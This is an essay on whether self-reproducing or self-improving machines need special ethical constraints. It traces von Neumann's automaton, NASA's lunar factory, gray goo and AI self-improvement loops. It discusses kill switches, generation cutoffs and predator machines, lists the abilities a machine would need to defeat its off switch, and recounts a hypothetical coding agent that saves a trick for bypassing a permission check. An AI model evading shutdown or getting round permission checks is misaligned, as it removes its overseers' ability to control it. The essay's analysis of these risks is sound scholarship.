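# Whether machines that can reproduce or improve themselves need ethical constraints of their own

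## What would set a self-reproducing or self-improving machine apart

A self-reproducing machine makes working copies of itself, and those copies can make more copies. A self-improving machine changes its own design, or its successor's, to perform better. Most machines do neither. A lathe or a robot vacuum cleaner remains one machine, keeps the design its makers approved, and stops for good when its owner scraps it or its manufacturer recalls it. Here, "ordinary machine" means any machine of this kind.

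For more than seventy years people have asked whether machines that can reproduce or improve themselves need ethical constraints that ordinary machines do not. The question began as theory, with lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1948 and 1949, but there are now real cases. Laboratories have built small robots that assemble replicas of themselves from prepared modules, and computer programs routinely copy themselves. AI systems increasingly generate training data and revise their own tools. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that some also help improve the procedures that produce later versions.

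### The two capacities

Engineers in a 1980 NASA summer study listed five things a self-reproducing or self-improving machine might do. Production turns input into useful output and leaves the machine unchanged. Replication makes a complete copy of the machine. Growth increases its mass while keeping the original design intact. Repair restores it without changing the number of machines, their designed mass or their complexity. In evolution, as the study uses the term, the machine becomes more complex by adding, removing or altering parts.

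Of the five, only replication raises the number of machines that can do all this. A factory that doubles its floor area has grown, but it has reproduced only if it builds a second factory that can also build factories. That condition greatly affects how many machines result. A plant that makes ten robots a day, none of which can copy themselves, has made 3,650 after a year. If one robot and all its copies each make one copy a day, there are 1,024 robots after ten days.

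The NASA engineers use "evolution" to mean one machine altering itself. Biologists use the word for what happens in a population when copies differ, later copies inherit the differences, and some variants leave more descendants than others. Self-reproduction does not guarantee evolution in the biological sense. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, note that some physical robots have reproduced themselves as identical clones, which have no heritable variation for selection to act on.

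Self-improvement is a looser term, applied both to a language model that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake and to a software agent that rewrites its own code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats the two as categorically different. Gong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of improvement by what lasts. Local improvement changes behaviour only within one episode. Persistent adaptation carries a change into later use, as when an agent saves a new skill. Recursive development changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or accept future changes. Correcting a draft does not change the model's design, so it falls outside self-improvement as defined above.

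In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy set out similar levels, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. The lowest is self-modification with no gain in performance, as in a polymorphic virus, a malicious program that keeps altering its own code. Weak recursive self-improvement, such as an automated search for better neural network layouts, raises performance inside a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement also improves the ability to improve, so each version is better than the last at making the next.

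*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an improvement loop that runs through people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing equipment together, so self-improvement does not require a single machine that edits itself. In its account, the loop's defining feature is that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. Including people complicates the ethical question but also helps, because as long as they fill some of the roles in the loop, rules can be addressed to them.

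### Rules for makers, rules in the machine, duties to the machine

"Ethical constraints of their own" can mean several things. Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, distinguished the ethics of the people who design and use robots, the ethical systems designers build into robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. He thought a good framework should cover all three, with preventing harm as its main purpose.

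Isaac Asimov's stories made the idea of built-in rules for robots familiar. His three laws forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; require it to obey human orders; and require it to protect itself, with each law giving way to those before it. The laws fail as engineering. In *Principles of robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) ask how a robot could know all the ways in which a person might come to harm. They also object, more basically, that any law should apply to the people who design and use robots rather than to the robots.

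Asimov's laws also don't require a robot that builds other robots to make them obey the same laws. In a two-part article for the magazine *Computer* in 1993 and 1994, Roger Clarke identified further laws that the stories assumed but didn't state. One was a "Procreation Law", which forbids a robot to take any part in designing or making another robot unless the laws will bind the new robot too. Clarke reasoned that a world full of robots would naturally leave their design and manufacture to other robots. Without such a law, a single lapse would produce a robot bound by none of the laws.

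Duties to a machine arise only if it has moral status, for instance because it can suffer. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that if such a machine could copy itself, two norms held in many societies could conflict. One is that people may decide for themselves how many children to have, and the other is that society must provide for children whose parents cannot. A copy of a program is mature from the start and can begin copying itself at once. If one such mind wanted the largest possible clan, its copies would want the same, and they would soon be unable to pay for the computers they ran on. Society could not uphold both norms for long if the clan grew faster than the economy. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, would avoid this problem by having nobody build a robot that is a person, since she holds that robots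 are property and that owning persons is wrong.

On all three readings, a constraint is distinct if it would be pointless for a machine that can neither copy nor change itself. A rule requiring an emergency stop button is not distinct, because the button makes sense on a bandsaw, though it might also be useful on a replicator (any machine or program that can reproduce itself). A cap on the number of copies is distinct, and so is a duty to repeat the safety tests after each change the machine makes to its own design. Clarke's Procreation Law falls just short because, although it would be pointless for a vacuum cleaner, it would apply to an ordinary factory arm that welds robots of another model. The test only identifies which rules are distinct, and a distinct rule can still be unnecessary or bad.

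### The baseline for ordinary machines

The comparison starts with what already applies to robots that do not copy or redesign themselves. A British group set this out clearly in September 2010, at a retreat held jointly by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, and its counterpart for the arts and humanities. The group's members came from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. Their Principles of Robotics went online in 2011 and appeared in a journal in 2017.

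There are five principles. First, nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security. Second, humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law. Third, robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure. Fourth, robots are manufactured artefacts, so no one should use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users. Fifth, people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

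Boden and colleagues suggest a licence and register as one way to meet the last principle. They prefer the British system for cars, which records a keeper for each vehicle, to the one for dogs and cats, which at the time did not require a registered owner. The choice is sensible for ordinary machines, because a car enters the register when a factory builds it and somebody sells it. But a self-reproducing robot would be more like a dog, in that it could produce offspring without any official knowing.

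The group considered robots that learn. It wrote that designers may have to think ahead because a robot can adapt its behaviour, and users may make it do things its designers never foresaw. Even then, the responsibility falls on one or more human beings. None of the five principles deals with robots that make other robots.

### Five candidate differences

The most obvious difference is that self-reproducing machines can multiply without a new human decision, whereas every additional ordinary machine exists because somebody ordered, paid for and built it. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the software engineer Bill Joy wrote that a bomb goes off once, but "one bot can become many". He considered replication within computer networks mostly a nuisance and feared it far more in the physical world. Eiben and colleagues compare the danger to a locust plague, in which a single insect matters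 little but the swarm strips a region of its crops. Product testing could therefore show that an individual machine is harmless without showing that the population is safe.

Faults can also pass from one version to the next. Gong and colleagues describe two hypothetical coding agents that find the same trick for getting round a permission check. One uses it once and retains nothing, while the other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high score for the finished task and uses the trick again. A model trained on the second agent's work may pick up the same shortcut. In the second case, an evaluation that rewarded results and overlooked permissions selected the fault, and the agent's memory preserved it. Deleting the original source may then not remove the later effects. Gong and colleagues caution that similar faults in several descendants do not prove inheritance, since a shared cause could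 have produced each of them separately.

Self-improvement also makes approval harder to rely on. A regulator or manufacturer tests a particular design, and the result holds only while the machine keeps that design, which a self-improving system may not do. The system can become better at its task while a safeguard weakens, as when further training makes a language model more capable but less reliable at refusing harmful requests. If the system also revises the evaluator used to judge its changes, and does so using outputs the old evaluator preferred, the old blind spots may become entrenched. Eiben and colleagues similarly argue that controlling robots that evolve is unlike controlling the production of fixed things such as cars.

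A self-reproducing machine would also be harder to shut down than an ordinary one, whose off switch is in the same place as the danger. Every copy would have to be switched off, including copies nobody knows about, because a single survivor that is able to reproduce can restore the population.

The last candidate is the distance between a harm and a responsible person. Eiben and colleagues observe that the builders of an evolutionary system construct the process that makes the working robot rather than the robot itself. Responsibility for an outcome usually requires some control over it, and each generation of copies or redesigns adds another step between the builders and the outcome. Philosophers call the resulting problem a responsibility gap. Asaro holds that whoever designs a robot's learning method remains responsible for how well it works, though he allows that a robot's relationship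 to its designers might one day resemble a grown child's relationship to its parents.

### Whether these are differences of degree

A sceptic can match every item on the list with something familiar. Car plants build cars by the hundred thousand, and an error in the drawings affects all of them. Manufacturers send software updates to products they sold years ago, and in a recall they already have to trace units that are in strangers' hands. Questions about responsibility also arise with robots that do not copy themselves. The philosopher Paula Boddington, in a commentary summarised on the University of Oxford's *principles of robotics* page, argues that the part a robot plays within a complex system of agency may be hard to identify, and that replacing human agency with robots may itself affect who counts as responsible.

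Existing law can also handle more of these problems than the list might suggest. Asaro notes that the makers of mass-produced robots are already liable for the harm their products do, and that courts regularly settle questions of responsibility within corporations, which, like robots, are not individual people. Bryson, who helped to draft the EPSRC principles, took their overall message to be that responsibility for a robot is no different from responsibility for any other product, so existing law should be adequate. On this view, the existing rules against selling unsafe products would apply to a firm that released a machine which multiplied out of control.

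Bryson adds that the message does not hold for robots that are unique works of art, are built unsafely or irresponsibly, or can suffer. She does not list self-reproducing robots, but this is little evidence of her view of them, because the principles were about present-day robots.

The sceptic's case seems strongest on responsibility, where the problem already exists, and weakest on numbers. A car plant stops when people stop ordering cars or supplying steel, and a manufacturer can test an update before sending it out. A replicator or self-improving system has no person at the corresponding step. The sceptic can still reply that the existing duty to make products safe covers these machines and merely takes more work to fulfil. How much more depends on the machine, and can be calculated for recalls.

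### The arithmetic of a recall

Suppose a manufacturer has 1,024 ordinary machines in use and discovers a dangerous fault. A recall that catches 99% of them leaves about 10. The danger is a hundredth of what it was, and it can only shrink as the remaining machines wear out.

If a recall catches 99% of 1,000 machines, 10 remain. If those double in number each period, there will be 1,280 after seven periods, more than before the recall. A recall that catches 99.9% leaves one machine, which becomes 1,024 after ten periods, so the more thorough recall gains only about three periods. How much time the manufacturer has depends on the length of a period. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect that copying software could take minutes or hours if hardware were no obstacle, in which case the manufacturer would have less than a day. If the machine is a factory that needs a year to build a copy of itself, there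 is time for another recall.

Repeated removal can succeed where a single recall fails. If each machine makes x copies per period, N machines become N(1 + x). Removing a share f of them leaves N(1 + x)(1 − f), and for the number to hold steady this must equal N, which gives

f = x/(1 + x).

If each machine makes one copy of itself per period, half of the machines must be removed every period to keep the population constant. The share rises to three quarters if each makes three copies, and to nine tenths if each makes nine. Slow replicators are much easier to contain: if ten machines make one copy between them per period, removing about 9% is enough. Removing more than the required share shrinks the population, sometimes quickly. A 99% recall after every doubling would cut 1,024 machines to about 20 in the first round and, on average, to fewer than one in the second.

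Replicators can therefore be recalled in principle, but the recall has to remove machines faster than they copy themselves and continue until none that can reproduce is left. Shortages of materials, power or hardware would help by slowing the growth assumed in these calculations. Inheritance would make recall harder. Some of the 10 survivors may have escaped by luck, others because of a trait such as a faulty radio that never received the stop signal. If their copies inherit the trait, the next recall will catch fewer than 99%. Eiben and colleagues expect something similar from evolving robots, which could adapt in ways that evade existing controls, so people would have to keep revising the controls in a kind of arms race.

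## The first designs and the first worries, 1948 to 1982

People worried about self-reproducing machines long before anyone could design one. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a newspaper letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines". As Taylor and Dorin recount in *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020), he argued that people were creating their own successors. He expected machines to treat people kindly while they needed people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring, but he thought machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own. He proposed destroying all machines, including those that could never reproduce. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he added that a machine need not copy itself alone, because other machines had helped to make most of the machines that existed.

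In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", robots do most of the work in the factory that makes them, but they cannot make more robots without a secret formula that the humans keep in a safe. When the robots revolt, the last humans plan to bargain with the formula but find that it no longer exists. Withholding the formula limits how many more robots can be made, but it does not protect people from the existing ones. Nanotechnologists later proposed a similar constraint, in which replicators would depend on people for something they need in order to multiply.

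### Von Neumann's automaton

John von Neumann became interested in the subject because he wanted machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems. It seemed that a machine could make only things simpler than itself, as a lathe is more complicated than the bolts it cuts. Living things are an exception, since their offspring are as complicated as they are and may become more so over many generations. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann (1948) showed that a machine could be an exception too. He adapted Alan Turing's idea of a universal computing machine, which can imitate any other computing machine given that machine's description. Von Neumann's machine reads a description and builds the thing described.

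The machine floats in a reservoir stocked with about a dozen kinds of elementary part. It has a constructor, which can build any machine from these parts if it has a description; a copier, which can duplicate any description; and a controller, which operates the other two. It also holds a description of its own. Reproduction takes three steps:

1. The controller makes the constructor follow the description and build the machine it specifies. The new machine does not yet have a description.
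2. The controller makes the copier duplicate the description without interpreting it.
3. The controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

If the description specifies a constructor, a copier and a controller, the new machine is a complete copy of the old one and can repeat the process.

A common objection to self-reproducing machines was that such a machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided the regress by using the description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. *Go Forth*, an article on self-replication, compares this to an architect's blueprint for a studio that includes a plan for a photocopier. The builders construct the studio and the photocopier, copy the blueprint, and leave the copy in the new studio. Cells use their DNA in the same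 two ways, though von Neumann worked out the logic some years before biologists understood how DNA replicates.

### Why copying errors matter for control

Let D stand for the three units and I for their description, so that the whole machine is D + I. Suppose the copier makes a mistake and turns I into I′. The constructor has worked from the correct original, so the child is D + I′, with a normal body and a faulty description. When the child reproduces, it both follows and copies I′, so the grandchild is D′ + I′. If D′ can still reproduce, all later descendants will inherit the fault, barring further errors. Damage to the body is not inherited. If the parent has a bent arm but can still build properly, its children will have straight arms, because the bend is not in the description.

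Von Neumann compared errors in the description to genetic mutations and expected most to be lethal. But he also considered a machine whose description includes something extra, labelled F, that plays no part in reproduction. An error in the description of F changes F but doesn't affect the machine's ability to reproduce.

Von Neumann was thinking of by-products, but F could equally be a safety device, such as a receiver for a stop signal. An error that disabled the receiver would not slow the machine's reproduction. The device would be more secure if the machine could not reproduce without it. Inspectors would also need to check both the machine and the description in every copy, because the child D + I′ would pass a physical examination even though its own children would be faulty. Both precautions are specific to self-reproducing machines, since an ordinary machine has no offspring to inherit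 its faults.

A fault can become more common as machines reproduce, because faulty machines pass it on to their copies. Suppose a factory makes 1,024 ordinary machines, each with a 1% chance of having a faulty safety device. About 10 will have the fault. Now suppose one sound replicator and its descendants each make one copy per period, and each act of copying has a 1% chance of spoiling the description of the device. After ten periods there are again 1,024 machines, but the expected number of sound ones is 1.99 to the power of ten, or about 974, so about 50 carry the fault. After twenty periods the share of faulty machines is nearly 10%, while the factory's is still 1%. This assumes that the fault does not affect reproduction. If the fault helped machines reproduce, the share would rise faster.

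Von Neumann accepted heritable errors, which an engineer who wants identical copies would try to prevent. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, he knew that simpler schemes could achieve bare self-replication, but chose his because he wanted to know what machines would need in order to evolve.

Nobody had to control a self-reproducing machine at the time. Von Neumann finished a detailed design only for an abstract version, which exists on a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states. Taylor and Dorin note that the machine and its description would fill about 200,000 squares, and that some forty years passed before anyone ran even a simplified version on a computer. The design for a physical machine ignores energy and assumes a supply of ready-made parts, so the machine would stop when the parts ran out.

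### Moore's plants and Dyson's licence

Edward Moore (1956) proposed a machine without that limit in *Artificial Living Plants*. It would sit on a seashore, take its raw materials from air, sea water and sand, and run on sunlight. It would make its own wires, gears and tanks and assemble them into another machine. People would harvest the machines like cotton, for instance for the magnesium in their frames. Moore guessed that the design might take five or ten years and cost as little as $50 million to $75 million if simple chemical processes were available, and decades and hundreds of millions if they were not.

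If the machines doubled in number every year, a single machine would become more than a billion in 30 years. Moore wrote that people could not let them reproduce indefinitely, because they would soon fill the oceans and the continents. He called for international controls and an allocation of areas for production and harvesting, and he expected ecologists to worry that the machines would compete with natural plants for sunlight. He also thought it safer, at least at first, for the machines to copy themselves exactly, since machines that mutated might "take on undesirable characteristics".

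The limit on numbers and the insistence on exact copying are constraints specific to self-reproducing machines, but allocating areas is not, because governments also divide fishing grounds among ordinary boats. Moore described no mechanism for stopping reproduction, so only harvesting would keep numbers down. If the population doubled each year, harvesters would have to take half of it annually, and they would do so only if it was profitable. Moore observed that a machine that extracted gold from the sea would soon make gold nearly worthless. Harvesting could therefore fail to control the machines just when they were most numerous.

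The physicist Freeman Dyson imagined how a legislature might deal with a replicator. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace his thought experiments on self-replicating machines to a lecture he gave in 1970. In one of them, a small automaton builds copies of itself from the silicon and aluminium in desert rock and turns sunlight into electricity. The descendants of a single automaton could produce ten times as much power as the United States. After bitter debate, Congress authorises it to multiply, on condition that each machine stores a record of the original landscape at its site and restores the land to its former appearance if the site falls out of use.

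Dyson's fictional licence is an early example of a legal constraint written for a replicator. Mining companies often have the same duty to restore the land, but this licence is distinct because it permits the machine to multiply and requires every descendant to carry the duty. That requirement would be hard to guarantee, because a copying error could delete the restoration program and leave the machine able to reproduce. It also doesn't limit how many machines there are.

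In a sequel, the company behind the automaton sells developing countries an "egg machine", which grows within a few years into a complete system of basic industries. The company's guarantee holds only if the buyer keeps people out of the construction area while the system grows. This is an ordinary safety rule, like one for a blasting site. Once the system is complete, the buyer may modify it at will, so the company's approval of the original design would be little guide to later ones.

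In his 1972 lecture *The World, The Flesh and the Devil*, at Birkbeck College in London, Dyson preferred to keep most replicators away from Earth. In a passage that appears in Impearls' *Innumerable as the Starrs of Night* (2002), he considered machines that would multiply in the oceans and collect minerals, but suggested that people might prefer corals and oysters to do the job more quietly. He proposed that replicators have a "subdued and self-effacing role" on Earth and multiply freely on the Moon, on Mars and among the asteroids, where he saw no risk to Earth's ecology. A rule confining replicators to space would be a distinct constraint, because it guards against proliferation.

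### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA engineers who met in the summer of 1980 also wanted to put self-replicating machines in space. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, published the team's plan to land a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. The seed would use only local resources to develop into a system that could manufacture goods, grow and replicate. The team expected it to reproduce its own mass in one year. Much of the engineering concerned closure, the team's term for whether the factory could make all the materials and parts it needed and do all the assembly. Engineers on Earth could redesign new factories by remote control instead of having the system make exact copies, so people would still approve each design change.

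The economic appeal was strong. The team imagined a factory that spent 20 years expanding a thousandfold before it sold anything. If each unit of capacity then produced goods worth its original cost every year, and inflation ran at 10%, the factory would repay the whole investment after about two days of production.

The team warned that on Earth a compact, freely replicating system could compete with people for living space and energy, and "could also smother us in its waste products". Even a controlled system might wreck economies by flooding them with goods. The team thought a system in orbit or on the Moon would have no established human presence to compete with, but small gas leaks from millions of machines could give the Moon enough of an atmosphere to disable equipment that needs a vacuum.

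The team also asked who would own a factory's offspring. Suppose one country leases a factory from another, and the factory uses local soil to build a second one. The lease might require the country to hand over the new factory to the original's owner, or let it keep the new factory and pay royalties. Either arrangement could become very complicated after a few generations, and the team did not choose between them. Leases of breeding animals offer a partial precedent, since the parties have to agree on who keeps the young. Ownership would matter for safety as well as profit, because it is hard to hold anyone legally responsible for a machine if nobody knows whose it is.

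A manufacturer might avoid the dispute by selling a "mule", an infertile factory that can make goods but lacks some software or process needed for replication. This constraint would be specific to self-replicating machines, but the team doubted that it would last. It expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" to restore fertility, and could not easily see how any government, company or private body could hold back the technology for long. The objection is strongest where the missing piece is software, because one buyer who obtained it could copy it for all the others, while a missing material would be harder to pirate.

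### Limiting numbers and switching off

The study's implications section is tentative. The team had little time for it and called it a blueprint for further work, but it contains an unusually wide range of ideas for controlling a population of machines.

For large factories, the team suggested a cutoff in the "genetic" instructions. Each generation would mark off one command, and replication would end after a set number of generations. Engineers on Earth could also send a signal over a special channel to cut the power to one factory, a group or all of them. The team expected cutting the power to be comparatively easy because a factory generates its power centrally, whereas a living body generates energy in every cell. It also thought engineers might be too busy keeping the factories on schedule to worry about them doing more than expected.

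The cutoff is specific to machines that replicate. The remote switch would be just as useful on a single ordinary factory, though replication makes it more important to be able to reach every machine at once. Copying errors threaten the cutoff in particular, because if one copy lost the counter, its descendants would go on multiplying after all the others had stopped.

Machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons worried the team more. Once a large population of these had built up, it might be almost physically impossible to control. The machines could have a built-in response to crowding, such as becoming infertile, shutting down or going to a central plant for disassembly. If direct control had failed, people might release predator machines designed to attack one kind of replicator or to dismantle any foreign machine they met. The team added that the predators would also need careful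 control.

It argued that a supply of predator machines that grows only linearly could control prey machines that multiply exponentially, provided that destruction is much faster than replication. This works only if the predators arrive early enough. Suppose the prey double every period, each predator dismantles ten of them per period, and people add 100 predators per period. If there are 1,900 prey at the start, their number rises to 4,400 after four periods and falls to zero by the seventh, but if there are 2,100, it grows without limit.

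The team then considered the view that people can always pull the plug. One difficulty is that civilisation comes to depend on its machines and institutions. The team asked whether anyone in 1980 could really "unplug" all computers, or the Social Security Administration. Ordinary machines pose the same difficulty if people rely on them enough.

The other difficulty is technical. The team asked whether engineers could build a replicator that could not stop outsiders from interrupting it. The team found no answer, so it asked instead what a machine would need to defeat its off switch. It listed the abilities to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs, and reconfigure its own body or instruments. A machine lacking any one of these probably could not work out how to prevent its deactivation. The team called for urgent research into whether all four together would be enough.

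None of these four abilities is unique to replicators, but a replicator is more likely to have some of them. A factory that repairs itself without human help must examine and replace its own parts, and one that works in unfamiliar surroundings may have to reprogram itself. A rule that forbade replicators to combine all four would be partly specific to them, but it would also restrict self-improving machines that never made a copy.

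### Rules that the machine could rewrite

The team thought Asimov's laws were an excellent statement of what was required but did not show how to achieve it. A machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably need some ability to reprogram itself, and might use it to bypass any rule its makers had given it. Wiring the rules in permanently would not solve the problem, because a machine skilled enough to build another could also rewire itself.

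Leaving the rules out of the machine's stored description would probably not help either. The engineer Richard Laing had shown in the 1970s that a machine could reproduce by inspecting its own structure, even if it started out knowing almost nothing about that structure. A machine that could read its own wiring might also learn how to change it. The team concluded that nobody could absolutely guarantee the good behaviour of an intelligent, conscious replicator. It suggested teaching such machines right and wrong instead. It expected them to follow a moral standard more faithfully than people do, but offered no evidence that they would.

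Selection could undermine the rules even if no designer intended it and no machine understood it. The team pointed out that if one machine began to reproduce at the expense of its other tasks, its descendants would inherit the trait and might soon dominate the population. Machines that helped their own kind and dismantled others could spread in the same way. A machine might then benefit from faking kinship to get repairs, materials or energy from unrelated machines. A population of identical machines would avoid these problems as long as the copying remained exact.

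Another weakness is that the constructor in von Neumann's scheme builds whatever the description specifies. The team compared this to the way a virus uses a cell's machinery to copy itself, and noted that a machine may follow instructions without knowing what they call for. So someone could turn a harmless factory into a source of harmful ones by replacing its description. The team asked how a lunar complex might detect subversive signals and software "viruses", and which methods of identifying friendly machines would be most reliable. Ordinary computers also need protection against false instructions, so this constraint is not unique to self-reproducing machines, but the damage would be greater if each corrupted factory went on to build others.

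### The standing of the machines

The team considered people's duties to replicators as well as rules for them. It wrote that if machines became sophisticated enough to cooperate, deceive and return favours, people might have no further right to command them and should "quietly emancipate them". It asked whether intelligent, sensitive robots that could replicate might count as legal persons, and therefore as slaves, and noted that modern law, unlike ancient Roman law, does not allow parents to enslave their children. It also asked whether machines more intelligent or sensitive than people should have greater civil rights, and remarked that many ethical philosophers, particularly supporters of animal liberation, might say yes.

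These were mostly questions, and the ability to replicate matters little to them. Intelligence and sensitivity are better grounds for moral standing than the ability to replicate, and a sterile robot could have both. The comparison with parents and children concerns human makers and their robots, so it would also apply to a robot that never reproduced. The duty to emancipate is therefore not specific to machines that replicate. It would, however, change the dispute over who owns a machine's offspring, because if the offspring were persons, neither the licensee nor the owner of the parent machine could own them.

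## The nanotechnologists' rules for replicators, 1986 to 2006

The NASA team had planned for self-replicating machines that weighed tons. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described ones the size of bacteria. The book introduced the word "nanotechnology" for manufacturing with control over individual molecules. Its central device was the assembler, a microscopic robot that would join molecules into products. Assemblers would work fast because small things can move quickly, and they could build more assemblers when an operator needed them. Over the next twenty years, Drexler and his colleagues wrote detailed rules for self-replicating machines, though nobody yet knew how to build the kind they feared.

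### Gray goo

Drexler saw that an assembler would be dangerous if it carried complete instructions for copying itself, could feed on living things and could move about. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he imagined artificial "bacteria" that would blow around like pollen, outcompete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". A laboratory accident might be enough to release them. The scenario became known as "gray goo", although Drexler noted that the replicators need not be gray or gooey. He thought the name made the point that replicators could outcompete all other life without being valuable, and could be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass.

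According to Reynolds's *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), Drexler first responded to the dangers by keeping his ideas to himself. He then realised that others could think of them too, and decided that steering the technology was more responsible than hiding it.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to quantify the scenario. Freitas estimated that the smallest replicator able to eat living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. All living things have a combined mass of about 5 quadrillion kilograms, and 23% of that is carbon, the main material of the machines Drexler had in mind. If nothing slowed the process, the descendants of one replicator could use up all this carbon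 in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

In practice several things would slow the replicators. Those that drifted on the wind would need about a month to reach the whole planet from one place, though an attacker who released them at 10,000 sites could cut this to six hours. Some designs would also need more sulfur than living things contain, and might copy themselves up to 41 times more slowly while they collected it.

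Heat is a harder limit to avoid. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would give off 100 million joules. At that rate, converting the biosphere would release up to 5 × 10²³ joules, about as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in a month. If the replicators released it all in two hours, they would heat the planet several hundred times as strongly as sunlight does, and would burn the biomass before they could convert it. They would need about 20 months to convert the biosphere while keeping the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas took to be near the threshold for immediate detection. To avoid being detected immediately by their heat, replicators would therefore have to spread slowly enough to leave time for a response.

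This conclusion depends on the figure of 100 million joules. Drexler had calculated that the waste heat might in theory be a thousand times lower, in which case the last doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in the environment. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that efficient.

He also considered replicators that would not begin by eating the biosphere, one of which would leave little time to respond. "Gray dust" would float in the air and live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, and the descendants of one particle could blot out the sun in two days. Existing instruments could detect the dust once it dimmed the sun by 1%, but full coverage would follow only about three and a half hours later. Better dust monitors might give earlier warning, and the dust would multiply more slowly once the particles began to shade one another.

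As a defence, Freitas proposed stockpiling robots that could not replicate and would catch the dust in nets. Like the NASA team with its predator machines, he calculated how many defenders were needed to keep a multiplying population from growing. The defenders' mass, as a fraction of the replicators' mass, must be at least the time a defender takes to disable one replicator divided by the time a replicator takes to copy itself. If disabling takes 10 seconds and copying takes 100, a kilogram of defenders can keep 10 kilograms of replicators from growing.

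Freitas thought that replicators able to eat the biosphere were highly unlikely to arise by accident, because they would be so hard to design. He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological machines that forage and replicate on their own, satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots, and long-term research on defences. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply of May 2000, objects that jet fighters and nuclear weapons made with nanotechnology would arrive well before any war between replicators. Even if all of Freitas's figures were right, they would not show that a safe path to the technology existed.

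### Giving the technology up

Freitas was writing partly in response to Bill Joy's April 2000 essay in *Wired*. Joy proposed that people "relinquish" the most dangerous lines of research in nanotechnology, genetics and computing. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) credits the essay with alerting many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

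Reynolds, a lawyer, thought a ban would run into four problems. A narrow ban, on building assemblers, would permit nearly all the research leading up to them, while a broad ban would also cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Researchers could easily hide forbidden work, because they used computers and microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. Officials would have to approve every borderline project. Above all, the ban would have to be perfect, because even if it stopped 99.999% of the research, the few projects that escaped it would give rogue states a monopoly, and nobody else would have the means to respond.

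The last argument assumes that defences against replicators are possible and that building them requires the research Joy wanted to stop. Freitas's calculations support this assumption, but Joy rejected it, replying that a shield against gray goo would itself be too dangerous to deploy. Freitas and Merkle note, however, that by late 2003 he was saying people should do whatever they could to give "the good guys" a head start.

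### The recombinant-DNA precedent

Reynolds preferred to copy the rules for genetic engineering, which also deals with things that reproduce. In the early 1970s the biologist Paul Berg was working on an experiment with tumour viruses and the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some scientists feared the experiment might create an infectious form of cancer, and he agreed to wait. In 1974 leading researchers called for a moratorium on experiments that might produce deadly bacteria or viruses. Their colleagues generally observed it until a conference at Asilomar, California, worked out more detailed guidelines in 1975. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded.

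Physical containment kept the organisms in the laboratory, and biological containment used organisms that could not survive outside it. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH gradually relaxed the rules. Many companies that took no NIH money followed the rules voluntarily. Reynolds counted this self-regulation as a success, with the drawback that it worked so smoothly that the American public hardly discussed genetically modified products until the late 1990s.

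Both kinds of containment also apply to artificial replicators. Reynolds suggested that safety rules might require a replicator's blueprint to depend on elements that do not occur in the natural environment. Enforcement is harder to reproduce, because the NIH could attach conditions to its grants, while nanotechnologists who wrote guidelines for one another had no similar way to make anyone follow them.

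### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler founded, drew up its guidelines during and after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Drexler, Merkle and Reynolds took part. The group was still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's essay came out. Foresight invited Joy to a discussion of the draft in May 2000, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The institute published version 3.7 of the guidelines in June.

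Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, set out version 6. It defines an autonomous replicator as a device that meets two conditions:

1. It contains enough machinery for processing materials and making parts to build a device like itself.
2. It contains enough design instructions, and the means of interpreting them, to direct the work.

These roughly match the constructor and the description in von Neumann's automaton. A machine that lacks either is not an autonomous replicator. A factory that turns out a million identical razors fails the first condition because it makes razors, not copies of itself. A robot arm that can assemble another arm only by following instructions from an outside computer fails the second. The definition does not specify where the materials and energy come from. A machine that carries its own plans but needs a part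 only people can supply could arguably count as autonomous, although it could never replicate out of control.

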